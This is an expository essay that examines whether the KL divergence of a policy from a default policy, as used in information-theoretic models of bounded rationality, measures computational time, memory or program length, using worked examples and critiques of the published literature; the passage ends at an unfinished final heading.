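# KL Divergence and the Time and Memory Cost of Computing a Policy

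## What do the information cost and the computational cost of a policy measure?

Bounded rationality is the study of decisions by agents with limited time, memory and attention. Classical decision theory describes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, and it ignores the effort of finding that action. From the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms search only until they find an option that is good enough. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that meets a predator. If the antelope stopped to consider every possible flight path, it would be killed before it finished.

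One family of models represents this limitation as an information cost. The agent has a default way of acting, and any departure from it incurs a cost measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. This cost can be calculated from the agent's choice probabilities before and after deliberation, without knowing anything about the brain or machine that did the deliberating. Time and memory use, however, depend on that brain or machine. Early on, the theory's developers asked whether the information cost tracks time and memory use, but they left the question open.

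### Policies, defaults and the information cost

A driver has four routes to work. Each morning the driver hears a traffic report (the state) and picks a route (the action). A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each action. It is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1. The default policy, also called the prior, is the distribution over actions that the driver would follow without deliberating. In this example, it gives each route probability 0.25. This morning the driver hears that the ring road is clear, and the driver's policy gives the ring road probability 0.7 and each of the other three routes 0.1.

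The KL divergence of a policy P from a default Q is the average, under P, of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is measured in bits. For the driver it is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 1.040 − 0.397 = 0.643 bits. The divergence is zero for a driver who stays with the default and 2 bits for one who always takes the ring road, which is the maximum for any policy against a uniform default over four actions. If the default gave some route probability zero and the policy used it anyway, the divergence would be infinite, so these models give every available action a nonzero default probability.

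The divergence measures the change from a default policy to a new one, so it depends on the default. A policy of taking the ring road 70 per cent of the time and splitting the rest evenly has a divergence of zero for a driver who already does this. For a driver whose default gives the ring road a probability of only 0.01 and each alternative 0.33, the same policy has a divergence of about 3.77 bits.

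With many possible reports, the models average the divergence over states, and the choice of default matters more. Suppose there are four equally likely reports, each naming a different route as clear, and the driver always takes the clear route with probability 0.7. Over a year, the driver takes each route on a quarter of the trips. If the default is these overall frequencies, the average divergence is again 0.643 bits. With this default, the average divergence is the mutual information between report and route, which psychologists call policy complexity. A neighbour who takes the ring road with probability 0.7 whatever the report also averages 0.643 bits from a uniform default, but has a mutual information of zero because the report doesn't affect the neighbour's choice.

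Both versions are in current use. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) uses the KL divergence from a default as the information cost when the agent faces a single decision, and the mutual information when it faces many states. In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, Ortega (2026) builds the agent's own action frequencies into the objective from the start. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, give one reason to prefer these frequencies when the agent can choose its default, which is that they are the optimal prior, the one that minimizes the average divergence for a given policy.

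The information cost of a policy is its divergence times a price. Subtracting it from expected utility gives the free energy objective:

F(P) = Σ P(a) U(a) − (1/α) D(P‖Q)

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, and the divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.693 nats). α is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics, and 1/α is the price of information. Bhandari writes β for α, and some early papers use α for the price of information.

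If the clear route has a utility of 1 for the driver, the others have a utility of 0, and α is 1.95, the default policy scores 0.25 with no penalty. Always choosing the ring road earns a utility of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.71, for a net score of 0.29. Choosing it with probability 0.7 earns 0.7 and incurs a penalty of 0.23, for a net score of 0.47, which is the highest possible at this α. This is the Boltzmann policy, which maximises the free energy objective by weighting each default probability by the exponential of α times utility. As α grows, the Boltzmann policy approaches always choosing the best action, and as α approaches zero, it returns to the default.

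Bhandari describes the first of those limits as the state in which "the price of thought" has fallen to zero. The phrase shows how easily the information cost can be mistaken for a computational cost. In that limit the model parameter 1/α falls to zero, but finding the clear route among four, or among four million, takes as many steps as it did before.

### Time, memory, data and program length

The computational cost of a policy measures several resources needed to produce an action. Running time is the number of elementary steps between receiving the state and outputting the action. Working memory is the temporary storage those steps use. Stored data is what must stay in memory between decisions, and program length is the size of the instructions.

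A designer can usually reduce the memory needed to compute a policy by using more time, or reduce the time by using more memory. Suppose the driver's navigation device reads 20 road sensors, each showing "clear" or "jammed", which gives 2²⁰ possible reports, a little over a million. One device could store a lookup table that lists the action for every report. At two bits per entry, the table fills 256 kilobytes, and each answer takes a single retrieval. Another device could run a short program that adds up the delays on each route every morning. It would store almost no data but take more steps per answer. If the two devices always recommend the same route, they have the same policy, and so the same KL divergence from any default policy.

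This example relies on the distinction in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) between the agent function, an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, and the agent program, which implements that function on a particular machine. Run time and memory are properties of the program and the machine. Utility depends only on the function, provided the function includes when each action is produced. KL divergence also depends on the function rather than the program. The running time of a policy therefore means either the running time of a named program that implements it or that of the fastest such program on a stated machine.

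Their model of an automated mail sorter penalizes computation directly. The machine reads the address on each letter and picks a bin. Its designer can choose among several decision procedures, each with a run time t and a quality q, the expected reward from following its recommendation. If each unit of time reduces the reward by c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct. Like the free energy objective, this is a benefit minus a penalty. But t is the time a procedure takes on a machine, whereas D(P‖Q) measures the difference between two probability distributions. A modeller who uses the divergence in place of run time assumes that the two rise and fall together.

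### Finding a policy, writing it down, acting on it

"Computing a policy" can mean three different tasks. One is finding a good policy. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Running that program is no harder than running any other that keeps to the time limit, but finding it is harder, and Russell and Subramanian don't identify it. A designer may also do the search once, and the agent may then use the result for years.

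Another job is writing down the policy's probabilities, which takes four numbers for four routes. If a route instead has 30 junctions with a left or right turn at each, there are about 1.07 billion routes, each with its own probability.

The remaining job is to produce one action with the right probabilities, which can take far less computation than producing the list. If the turns are independent under the policy, 30 tosses of a suitably weighted coin give a complete route, and the billion probabilities need not be computed. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) observe in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that acting on the recommended policy requires just one random sample from it. They therefore propose ways to draw the sample without calculating the free energies of a decision tree, a calculation that they say does not scale to very large choice spaces.

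The examples that motivate the theory are mostly about finding a policy. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) describes an investor who reads about the options and asks at the local bank, losing returns in the meantime. The formula that follows this example contains only the initial and final choice probabilities, so it gives the investor's policy the same number whichever task an analyst wants to measure.

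### Three readings of the proxy claim

Some papers equate the two kinds of cost. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) quantifies computational resources as the information cost of moving from a prior strategy to a posterior one, and models an agent's limited resources as an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two. This needs no defence as a modelling choice, but as a claim about time or memory it could mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

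On the ranking reading, if policy A has a higher KL divergence from the default policy than policy B does, then producing A's actions takes at least as much of the resource as producing B's, using the most efficient method for each. The claim covers only the order of the two policies, not the size of the difference. A single pair in which the policy with higher divergence takes less of a resource would refute the claim for that resource.

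Under the conversion reading, the computational cost of a given algorithm is a definite function of the divergence. The usual candidate is random search. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that draws options from its default until one lands in a target set. If the target set has probability p, specifying it takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the search takes 1/p draws on average. Each additional bit therefore doubles the expected number of draws, so a target set that takes 10 bits to specify has probability 1/1,024 and takes 1,024 draws on average.

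Another conversion makes cost proportional to information. Ortega and Braun derive it in their 2012 paper from axioms about how costs combine, and they allow the unit of cost to be dollars, time or any other scale of effort. If the unit is time, each further bit adds a fixed number of seconds. The two conversions diverge quickly as the number of bits grows, so anyone who defends this reading has to specify which function they mean and for which algorithm. Even a correct conversion for random search would not give the computation time of an agent that has a faster method.

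On the bound reading, the divergence is a lower bound on how much of some resource any method must use. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) offers an interpretation of this kind, in which the divergence of a new plan from an old one is the minimal cost in bits of using the old plan to represent the new. Such a bound can be correct but still be a poor guide to how much an agent uses. A navigation device that runs for an hour to reach the driver's 0.643-bit policy satisfies a lower bound of 0.643 bits, and so does one that answers at once. The bounds also don't determine how policies rank in actual resource use, because a policy with a small bound may use far more than that minimum.

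### A question the theory left open

Ortega and Braun ended their 2011 paper by saying it would be interesting to relate their resource costs to the traditional ones of computer science, "like space and time requirements when computing optimal actions". The 2012 paper repeats the suggestion almost word for word. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues stated more directly that the exact relationship between information constraints and standard measures such as space and time "is not known".

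Three years later Gottwald and Braun used the KL divergence as "a proxy for any resource measure". They reasoned that any resource must be monotone in processed information, which the divergence measures. This extends the ranking reading to every resource, but they assume it without proof. The premise is close to a truism if "processed information" means whatever work the agent does. But the paper goes on to say that it means the divergence between prior and posterior, which makes the premise a substantive claim about programs, and the 2015 paper gives no grounds for it. Shortly afterwards Gottwald and Braun say that minimising the divergence minimises the number of bits required to generate the actions, which sounds more like a floor than a ranking.

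Gottwald and Braun later narrowed the claim in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020). They note that any cost of this form depends only on the initial and final distributions, not on the process between them. They compare the theory to thermodynamics and coding theory, which give bounds on what is achievable but no mechanism for achieving it. They still accept the divergence as a stand-in when a single resource varies, such as processing time. When time, memory and power consumption are all involved, they write, a single cost cannot determine how to weigh them against one another without further assumptions about the process.

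## Why would anyone expect KL divergence to measure the cost of deciding?

The most direct way to model an agent with limited time would be to measure the computing time of each policy, subtract it from the policy's utility, and have the agent pick the policy with the highest result. Ortega and colleagues considered this approach in 2015 and rejected it. The case for the information cost starts from their reason for doing so.

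### The regress argument

An agent without limits chooses the policy π that maximises U(π). If its thinking has a cost, it instead maximises U(π) − C(π), where C(π) might be the running time of the search that evaluates π. Finding this new maximum also takes effort, which the model leaves out. To be consistent, the modeller has to subtract a further cost C′(π), which creates a third problem with its own cost, and so on without end. The new problems also tend to be harder than the original. A driver who wants to spend the right amount of time choosing a route has to know how long each comparison would take and how much it would help, as well as which roads are clear.

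Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the cost of its own deliberation. They accept that agents can reason about their own reasoning, but deny that this can define bounded rationality.

Their alternative is an agent that knows nothing about its limits. It tries to maximise plain utility U, runs out of resources unexpectedly, and acts on whatever policy it has reached. The formal version uses a collection of penalty functions C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. The agent computes the best policy for U − C₁, then for U − C₂, and so on, in order of increasing penalty. One of these penalties is fixed in advance, unknown to the agent, and the computation stops when it reaches the matching policy. The agent never weighs a penalty against utility, and only an outside observer describes the final policy as a compromise between the two.

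Suppose the driver checks the four routes in random order, spending ten seconds on each, and remembers the fastest so far. If interrupted, the driver takes that route. After one check, each route has probability 1/4. After two, the probabilities are 1/2 for the fastest route, 1/3 for the next, 1/6 for the third and zero for the slowest. After three, they are 3/4 and 1/4 for the two fastest, and after four the driver always takes the fastest. The KL divergences from a uniform default are 0, 0.54, 1.19 and 2 bits. For this driver, every extra ten seconds of checking increases the divergence, so penalizing divergence looks reasonable.

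But the interruption model does not by itself imply that the penalty is KL divergence. After three checks this driver never takes either of the two slowest routes, whereas a Boltzmann policy with finite α gives every route some probability. So an observer would have to attribute a penalty other than KL divergence to this driver. The existence of such a penalty means little, because one can always construct an objective that makes a given policy optimal, as Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote.

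### Charging for programs instead

Russell and Subramanian had made much the same complaint twenty years earlier, in discussing the statistician I. J. Good's proposal that an agent should maximise expected utility minus the cost of deliberation, separately for each decision. In chess, working out which lines of play are worth examining can itself take a huge amount of computation. Their remedy is to have a designer pick one program for all the decisions the agent will face. The agent then only has to run the program, not search for it.

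They also analyze interruption at an unknown time, measuring computation only in seconds. In one example, a machine has three decision procedures with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then act on the best recommendation it has completed. If it runs the procedures in order, it has the 0.2 recommendation after 2 seconds and the 0.5 recommendation after 7, but it can't complete the third before the deadline. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slowest procedure would earn 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For n procedures with a total run time of L, the designer can find the best sequence in time proportional to n²L, so the regress stops after one step, which takes finite time.

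Ortega and colleagues could object that this designer knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines, and their agent does not. Russell and Subramanian partly answer this objection by constructing programs that meet a weaker, asymptotic standard of optimality under any real-time constraint.

In game theory, an equilibrium condition can replace a designer in choosing the program. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a game in which a player sees a long number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Under classical game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is, although most people would pass once the computation cost them more than the extra dollar. In Halpern and Pass's framework, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical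 model of a computer. The payoff depends on the machine's output and on its complexity for that input, which can stand for running time, memory or program size. An equilibrium is a set of machines from which no player gains by switching. Halpern and Pass state that they do not charge players for finding the best machine, and they assume that players already know it from experience or analysis.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, apply the same idea to a single agent. A problem arises if the agent can choose its machine to suit the particular number it is given, because the best choice is then a machine that just prints the right answer, with almost no computation. The paper therefore gives the agent a probability distribution over each machine's output and running time, and has it choose under that uncertainty. It also lets a machine's complexity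 include how hard the machine is to think of.

These complexity measures can rank policies in the opposite order to KL divergence. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, Halpern and Pass give any fixed move a complexity of 1 and any randomised strategy a complexity of 2. The game then has no equilibrium, because the usual solution is to randomise evenly and each player could reduce complexity by switching to a fixed move. KL divergence from a uniform default is zero for the even mixture and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for "always play rock". Halpern and Pass can get their result without an arbitrary penalty for randomness, because a machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, and 1/3 is never one of them. A machine without that limit can toss twice, assign a move to each of three outcomes and start again on the fourth, but no fixed number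 of tosses is always enough, whereas playing rock takes one step.

The regress argument gives no reason to prefer KL divergence to seconds, so choosing KL divergence needs a separate argument. The free energy objective is itself a utility minus a cost, so an agent that deliberately maximised it would face the same regress. Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress because their agent does not maximise the objective, and only an observer describes the agent as maximising it. A modeller who measures the cost in seconds can avoid the regress in the same way, since an interrupted agent uses up seconds whether or not it can reason about them.

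### Why the cost must be a logarithm

That argument starts from the random search introduced earlier, in which an agent draws from a reference set B until it hits a smaller target set A. Ortega and colleagues define the decision complexity C(A|B) as the cost of specifying the target given the reference, and they impose three requirements on it:

- **Probability only.** The cost is a continuous function f of the probability that a draw from B lands in A, and of nothing else.
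- **Additivity.** Narrowing the options in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing them in one.
- **Monotonicity.** The lower the probability of the target, the higher the cost.

The probability of drawing a heart from a full pack of cards is 1/4, and the probability that a heart is the ace is 1/13. The probability of drawing the ace of hearts is the product, 1/52. Additivity means that the cost of 1/52 is the cost of 1/4 plus the cost of 1/13. In general, the cost f satisfies f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

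Only a logarithm behaves this way. If a probability of 1/2 costs c, then 1/4 must cost 2c, 1/8 must cost 3c, and the square root of 1/2 must cost c/2. Continuity determines the values between, and monotonicity makes c positive, so f(p) = −(1/α) log p, where α sets the unit. In bits, without the factor 1/α, narrowing the pack to hearts costs 2 and narrowing hearts to the ace costs 3.70, for a total of 5.70, or log₂ 52.

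A whole policy can also be described as a target set. The driver's default splits into 28 equally likely cells, seven for each route. Deliberation discards cells until the remaining ones match the proportions of the new policy. To take the ring road with probability 0.7 and each of the other three routes with probability 0.1, the driver can keep all seven ring-road cells and one cell for each other route, ten in all. The decision complexity of the change is log₂(28/10), or 1.485 bits.

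Ortega and colleagues split this total into two parts:

C(P|Q) = Σ P(x) C(x∩P | x∩Q) + (1/α) D(P‖Q)

Here x∩Q is the set of cells that route x had at the start, and x∩P is the set it has at the end. The sum is therefore the average cost of narrowing within the chosen route. This cost is zero for the ring road, which kept all its cells, and log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits for each of the other routes. The driver takes one of these 30 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.842 bits. The remaining 0.643 bits are the KL divergence. Ortega and colleagues interpret this part as an additional cost of not knowing in advance which option the deliberation will end on.

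So even on these premises, KL divergence is only one component of the cost, and in this example less than half of it. The other component is the cost of narrowing within an option, which Ortega and colleagues turn into utility by defining an option's utility as a constant minus that cost. With α at 1.95, the ring road's utility exceeds that of the other routes by ln 7 / 1.95, which is almost exactly 1, the gap in the original example. The arithmetic is consistent, but utility now measures how much of an option survives the search, when originally it was about the driver getting to work on time.

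Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, repeats the derivation with the same three requirements under slightly different names. He then replaces the costs within each option with arbitrary numbers, which he treats as utilities, so the free energy objective can be used with any utility function. A modeller can also draw cells in suitable proportions for any such function. But the axioms don't establish that a given agent's deliberation discards possibilities in those proportions, which depends on the agent.

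### The premise that a complexity theorist rejects

Additivity is open to some doubt because it rules out the most obvious measure of search effort, the expected number of draws. When cards are drawn at random with replacement, finding a heart takes 4 draws on average and finding the ace among the hearts takes 13, for a total of 17, but finding the ace of hearts in the full pack takes 52. Decision complexity is additive because it is the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

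The more serious objection is to the requirement that cost depends on probability alone, which implies that any two equally probable targets cost the same to reach. Complexity theorists instead assume that the cost of reaching a target depends on how it is described and what a machine can do with the description. For example, among strings of 40 binary digits, one target could be the string of 40 zeros and another the string that opens a particular safe. If the reference set is uniform, each has probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and a decision complexity of 40 bits. A program can write 40 zeros in about 40 steps, while someone trying combinations on the safe needs about 550 billion attempts on average.

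Halpern and colleagues use a safe like this one to separate information from computation. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth a million dollars to anyone who learns it. If the agent learns the first 20 digits of the combination, its beliefs about the secret do not change, since every number still has probability 0.001. But the digits reduce the possible combinations from more than a trillion to about a million, so they are worth paying for.

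A defender of decision complexity can fairly reply that we should count over combinations instead of secrets. The probability of a correct guess then rises from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ and the decision complexity falls from 40 bits to 20, so the theory accounts for the help. This reply works because an agent opening a safe can only try a combination and see whether the door opens, and a failed attempt shows only that this combination is wrong. Under those conditions, only the proportion of successful options matters, and the requirement is correct.

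Ortega and colleagues restrict their search model to a domain that is "very large and unstructured". Their example is finding the longest straw in a big, disordered pile, where nobody can group the straws in a way that would shorten the search. The derivation is sound for agents that can only draw and test. It does not cover an agent that finds a name in an alphabetical list of a million by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 comparisons. An agent that went through the same list from the top would need 500,000 on average. Both agents start with the same uniform default and end with the same certain answer, so the KL divergence is the same for both. It does not account for structure that lets a program skip most of the options, which is what algorithm designers look for.

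In 2024, Ortega described the entropy tax as unavoidable and universal, without repeating the restriction to unstructured domains. The tax is unavoidable for anyone who accepts the three requirements, but it does not apply universally to running time, because the alphabetical list is an exception.

### Elementary computations

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, assume only that deciding reduces uncertainty and that reducing uncertainty uses up resources. Their basic step, called an elementary computation, moves some probability from one option to another that is at least as likely. This is the reverse of a Pigou–Dalton transfer in welfare economics, in which a richer person gives income to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. The driver gets from the uniform default to the 0.7 policy in three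 such steps, each moving 0.15 to the ring road from one of the other routes.

A distribution p′ contains more uncertainty than p if a finite number of these steps, along with any reordering of the options, turns p′ into p. A cost function is admissible if it rises whenever uncertainty falls in this sense. When the default is not uniform, Gottwald and Braun divide each option into equally likely cells, with more cells for more likely options, and apply the same definition to the cells.

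KL divergence is one of many admissible cost functions. These functions all rank two distributions the same way if elementary computations lead from one to the other, but some pairs aren't connected like this. Gottwald and Braun give the example of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which aren't connected because the first has more probability on its most likely option but less on its two most likely options combined. KL divergence from a uniform default assigns the first a higher cost, 0.085 bits against 0.063. Another admissible cost, the sum of the inverse fourth powers of the probabilities, reverses the order, with 528 for the first and 703 for the second, and the idea of reducing uncertainty gives no way to decide which order is right.

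Additivity again singles out KL divergence, this time for decisions made in stages. Suppose an agent first chooses a group of options and then an option within the group. Gottwald and Braun prove that KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only admissible cost for which the costs of the two stages always add up to the cost of choosing in one step. For a large family of other costs, the f-divergences, choosing in one step costs at least as much as the two stages together and can cost more.

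One member of that family is Σ P(a)²/Q(a) − 1, which assigns a cost of 7 to picking one of eight equally likely options in a single step. Halving the options three times costs 1 each time, or 3 in total. KL divergence gives 3 bits either way. The same numbers appear in search procedures, since an agent that discards options one at a time has to discard seven, while an agent with a sorted list needs three halvings. Gottwald and Braun cautiously suggest that KL divergence is the part of the cost that no cleverer strategy can remove, which is a form of the bound reading. They leave open when an admissible cost can be written as a multiple of the KL divergence plus a non-negative remainder.

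They also prove a theorem that supports the ranking reading in one setting. When the default and the utilities are fixed and α increases from zero, the Boltzmann policies trace a path from the default towards the best action, and every admissible cost rises along it. Within a single decision problem, KL divergence therefore ranks the recommended policies in the same order as any other admissible cost. If time or memory were an admissible cost, the ranking reading would hold along every such path. The theorem does not extend to comparisons between problems with different utilities, where the paths can be quite separate.

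### Is reducing uncertainty the same as computing?

Running time is not in general an admissible cost. With a uniform default, every admissible cost stays the same when the same probabilities are reassigned among the routes, so a policy that gives the ring road 0.7 has the same cost as one that gives the bridge 0.7. But the driver's computation consists of working out from the sensor readings which of the two should get the 0.7. The cost measures how strongly the driver favors one route, but not whether it is the right one.

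Gottwald and Braun do not count permutations as elementary computations because permutations do not reduce uncertainty. But a program's whole task can be to compute a permutation. An encryption program, for example, turns each possible message into a different coded message, so if a million messages were equally likely before encryption, a million coded messages are equally likely afterwards. By Gottwald and Braun's definition, the program performs no elementary computations, even though it may take thousands of steps.

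Another difficulty is that divergence may not rise steadily during a computation. The driver who checked routes one by one had a slightly better policy after each check, so divergence and time rose together. A navigation device that adds up the delays on all four routes in parallel may have nothing to recommend until the last sensor reading comes in. Its policy would stay at the default while it worked, then jump to certainty in the final step.

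All of this is consistent with what Gottwald and Braun prove. They write that the link between uncertainty reduction and resource cost depends on the process and on which resource one counts. Their examples of resources include comparisons, simulated moves, random samples and the number of data points available to a statistician, which limits evidence more than computation. They also describe the space of programs as "far more detailed" than the space of probability distributions their theory uses. An elementary computation is a step in that space of distributions, not a step of a program, so a theorem connecting the two would have to involve the program.

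### The argument from physics

Ortega and Braun had offered a physical motivation in 2012. According to Landauer's principle, fixing one bit of information in a physical device takes a minimum amount of work. They illustrate this with a piston that pushes a single gas molecule into a fraction p of a box's volume. At a constant temperature T, this takes work of −kT ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Decision complexity contains the same logarithm, so its bits can be converted into joules of work. At room temperature, one bit comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the driver's 0.643 bits to about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

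This quantity is the minimum work required, and it does not include the number of steps. The piston reaches the minimum only by moving very slowly, so the process that uses the least energy is among the slowest. The minimum applies only to information that a device erases, so a computer that kept all its intermediate results could in principle run for any number of steps without doing this work.

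Ortega and Braun extend the formula from the molecule to a coin, a door and a train, each with its own conversion factor between bits and work. The extension is hard to take literally. If an observer gives "facing north" a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2, setting the train to face north takes ten times as much work under the formula, but turning a south-facing train around takes the same fuel in both cases.

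## Can a policy far from the default be cheap to compute?

Suppose a small computer reads 20 road sensors and controls 20 warning signs. Each sensor shows "clear" (0) or "jammed" (1), and each sign is dark (0) or lit (1). The state and the action are each a string of 20 bits, with 1,048,576 possible values. All states are equally likely. The default policy tosses a fair coin for each sign, so every action has a default probability of 2⁻²⁰.

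Every deterministic policy has the maximum KL divergence from this default, 20 bits. In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (2015), Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues call the divergence between prior and posterior the computational cost of getting from one to the other. By that measure, every deterministic policy for the signs has the same computational cost, but some need far more time and memory than others.

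### Zeros, copies and a table

The simplest policy is "always output zeros", which keeps every sign dark. Its program is one line long and never reads the sensors. If writing or copying a bit counts as one step, the program takes 20 steps. The default takes longer because the computer must toss a coin before writing each bit. So a policy can be as far from the default as possible and still run faster than it.

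This policy is also a counterexample to the bound reading for program length. With a million signs, its divergence would be a million bits, but its program would grow by only the about 20 bits needed to write the number one million. It would take a million steps to run, but so would the default, since both have to write a million bits.

A defender can remove the KL penalty by using mutual information, which is zero for any policy that ignores the state. Zero is a sensible value for "always output zeros".

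It doesn't help with "copy the state", which lights each sign whose sensor shows a jam. This policy also takes 20 steps, and the computer needs to hold only one bit at a time. But over many days it produces every string equally often, so its action frequencies again match the uniform default, and its mutual information is 20 bits. No other single default for all states gives a lower average KL divergence. For example, if the default gave half its probability to the all-dark string, the divergence would be 1 bit when every road was clear and 21 bits in every other state, for an average of almost 21.

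Now suppose someone fills in a lookup table by tossing a coin 20 times for each state. The divergence is 20 bits as before. Running the policy is fast, because the computer uses the state as an address and copies out the entry. But the table has 1,048,576 entries of 20 bits each, or 20,971,520 bits (2.5 MiB) in total. Clever programming is very unlikely to shrink it. There are 2 to the power of 20,971,520 possible tables and far fewer short programs, so on any given machine fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the table.

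A small change to the table policy shows that the ranking reading is wrong for stored data. If the computer looks up the first 19 signs and tosses a coin for the last, the divergence falls to 19 bits, but the table still takes up 2.375 MiB. "Always output zeros" and "copy the state" have a higher divergence, 20 bits, and store almost nothing. Ranking policies by mutual information also gives the wrong order. In a full 20-sign table filled at random, some strings appear several times and about 37 per cent of the possible strings never appear. Its mutual information is therefore typically about 19.2 bits, less than for copying, even though the table stores far more data.

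None of these programs searches for anything, so the conversion from bits to random draws doesn't apply to them.

### The number of states

Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 20 bits here, whereas a lookup table grows with the number of states. One more sensor would double the table to 5 MiB, and 20 more would bring it to 2.5 TiB, with the mutual information still at 20 bits or less. (Psychologists can test which of the two matters to people by varying how many stimuli they have to remember.)

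The mismatch arises partly because mutual information is an average over states, while a table has to cover all of them. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* instead adds up the divergences at each state of a plan. For the table policy, the sum is 20 bits times 1,048,576 states, which is exactly the size of the table. However, the sum is the same for copying and for "always output zeros". The paper describes it as an advantage that the sum doesn't depend on how the agent represents the task, but the difference in memory between a one-line program and a 2.5 MiB table comes from the representation.

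Mutual information is a better guide to storage when the states are fixed and the mapping has no pattern that a program could use. Genewein and colleagues describe a shop that sees which of 13 products a customer has bought and recommends another. Recommending the best match for each product, such as a sleeve for a laptop, has a utility of 3. Recommending the bestseller in the product's category has a utility of 2.2. If the 13 purchases are equally likely, the specific policy has a mutual information of 3.70 bits and the category policy, with four categories, has 1.99 bits. The category policy scores higher if the penalty per bit is more than about 0.47 units of utility. It also needs a smaller table, roughly 26 bits instead of 48, because each entry picks one of only four recommendations.

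A policy's description length measures storage more directly. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines description length as the fewest bits that encode the policy within a chosen class of codes. If neighbouring states mostly have the same action, a code can store the boundaries between regions and one action for each region. The length depends on the class of codes. The policy "copy the state" has a different action in every state, so a list of regions is no shorter than the full table, but a programming language can express the policy in one line.

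### Trading memory for time

Many policies fall between copying and an arbitrary table. Suppose each sensor has a 20-bit number attached to it. The computer adds up the numbers of the jammed sensors and uses the last 20 binary digits of the total to set the signs. It can do all the additions each time, or it can store the totals for groups of sensors in advance:

| Grouping of the sensors | Stored data | Lookups per decision | Additions per decision |
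|---|---|---|---|
| 20 single sensors | 50 bytes | up to 20 | up to 19 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 320 bytes | 4 | 3 |
| 2 groups of 10 | 5 KiB | 2 | 1 |
| 1 group of 20 | 2.5 MiB | 1 | 0 |

As with the two navigation devices, all four programs have the same policy and the same divergence. Only the first two can run on a chip with 1 KiB of memory, and only the last two can meet a deadline that allows just two lookups. No single number for the policy can represent both the memory limit and the time limit.

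One option within information theory is to use several measures instead of one. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) puts separate limits on the rates at which information passes between an agent's sensors, memory and actuators. An agent with little memory may then do better to observe the same fact repeatedly than to remember it, while an agent whose sensors are more limited than its memory may do better to remember it. But these limits apply to how much information moves, so they don't capture the size of a fixed 2.5 MiB table that sends only 20 bits to the signs at each decision.

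### When the divergence is infinite

With some defaults, even a policy computed by a one-line program has an infinite divergence. Suppose the default always lights the first sign and tosses a coin for each of the other 19. It then gives the all-dark string probability zero, so the policy "always output zeros" has an infinite divergence, although its program hasn't changed. The Boltzmann policy could never choose the all-dark string either, however high its utility, because multiplying zero by the exponential of a utility still gives zero.

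Ortega and colleagues interpret points outside the reference set as ones the agent never inspects, perhaps because it knows they are bad or can't reach them. An infinite KL divergence makes sense on that interpretation, but it then describes which options are open to the agent, not how much work they take.

The problem also comes up with real choices. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (Evans, Ardon and Ganesh, 2025) analyses a game in which four players each receive 40 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token returns 0.4 to the player who gave it, and a selfish player gives nothing. If the default is to give nothing, a policy with any chance of giving one token has an infinite divergence, as does a policy of giving all 40. The divergence is also infinite if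 the default is a player's record of past contributions and the player then gives an amount they have never given before.

The usual fix is to give every unused action a small default probability. Evans and colleagues tried this, and the divergence still grew very quickly in the early rounds. Switching to an action with a default probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of divergence, and switching to one with a probability of one in a trillion adds about 40. The modeller chooses that probability, and the choice doesn't change the player's reasoning.

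They propose the Wasserstein distance instead, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. Switching from giving nothing to giving one token is a distance of 1, and switching to giving 40 is a distance of 40. The distance is always finite in this game, and it suits players who mostly changed their contributions by fewer than five tokens from round to round. It doesn't measure computation either, since a program that outputs "40" takes about as long as one that outputs "1".

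### Should known rules be part of the default?

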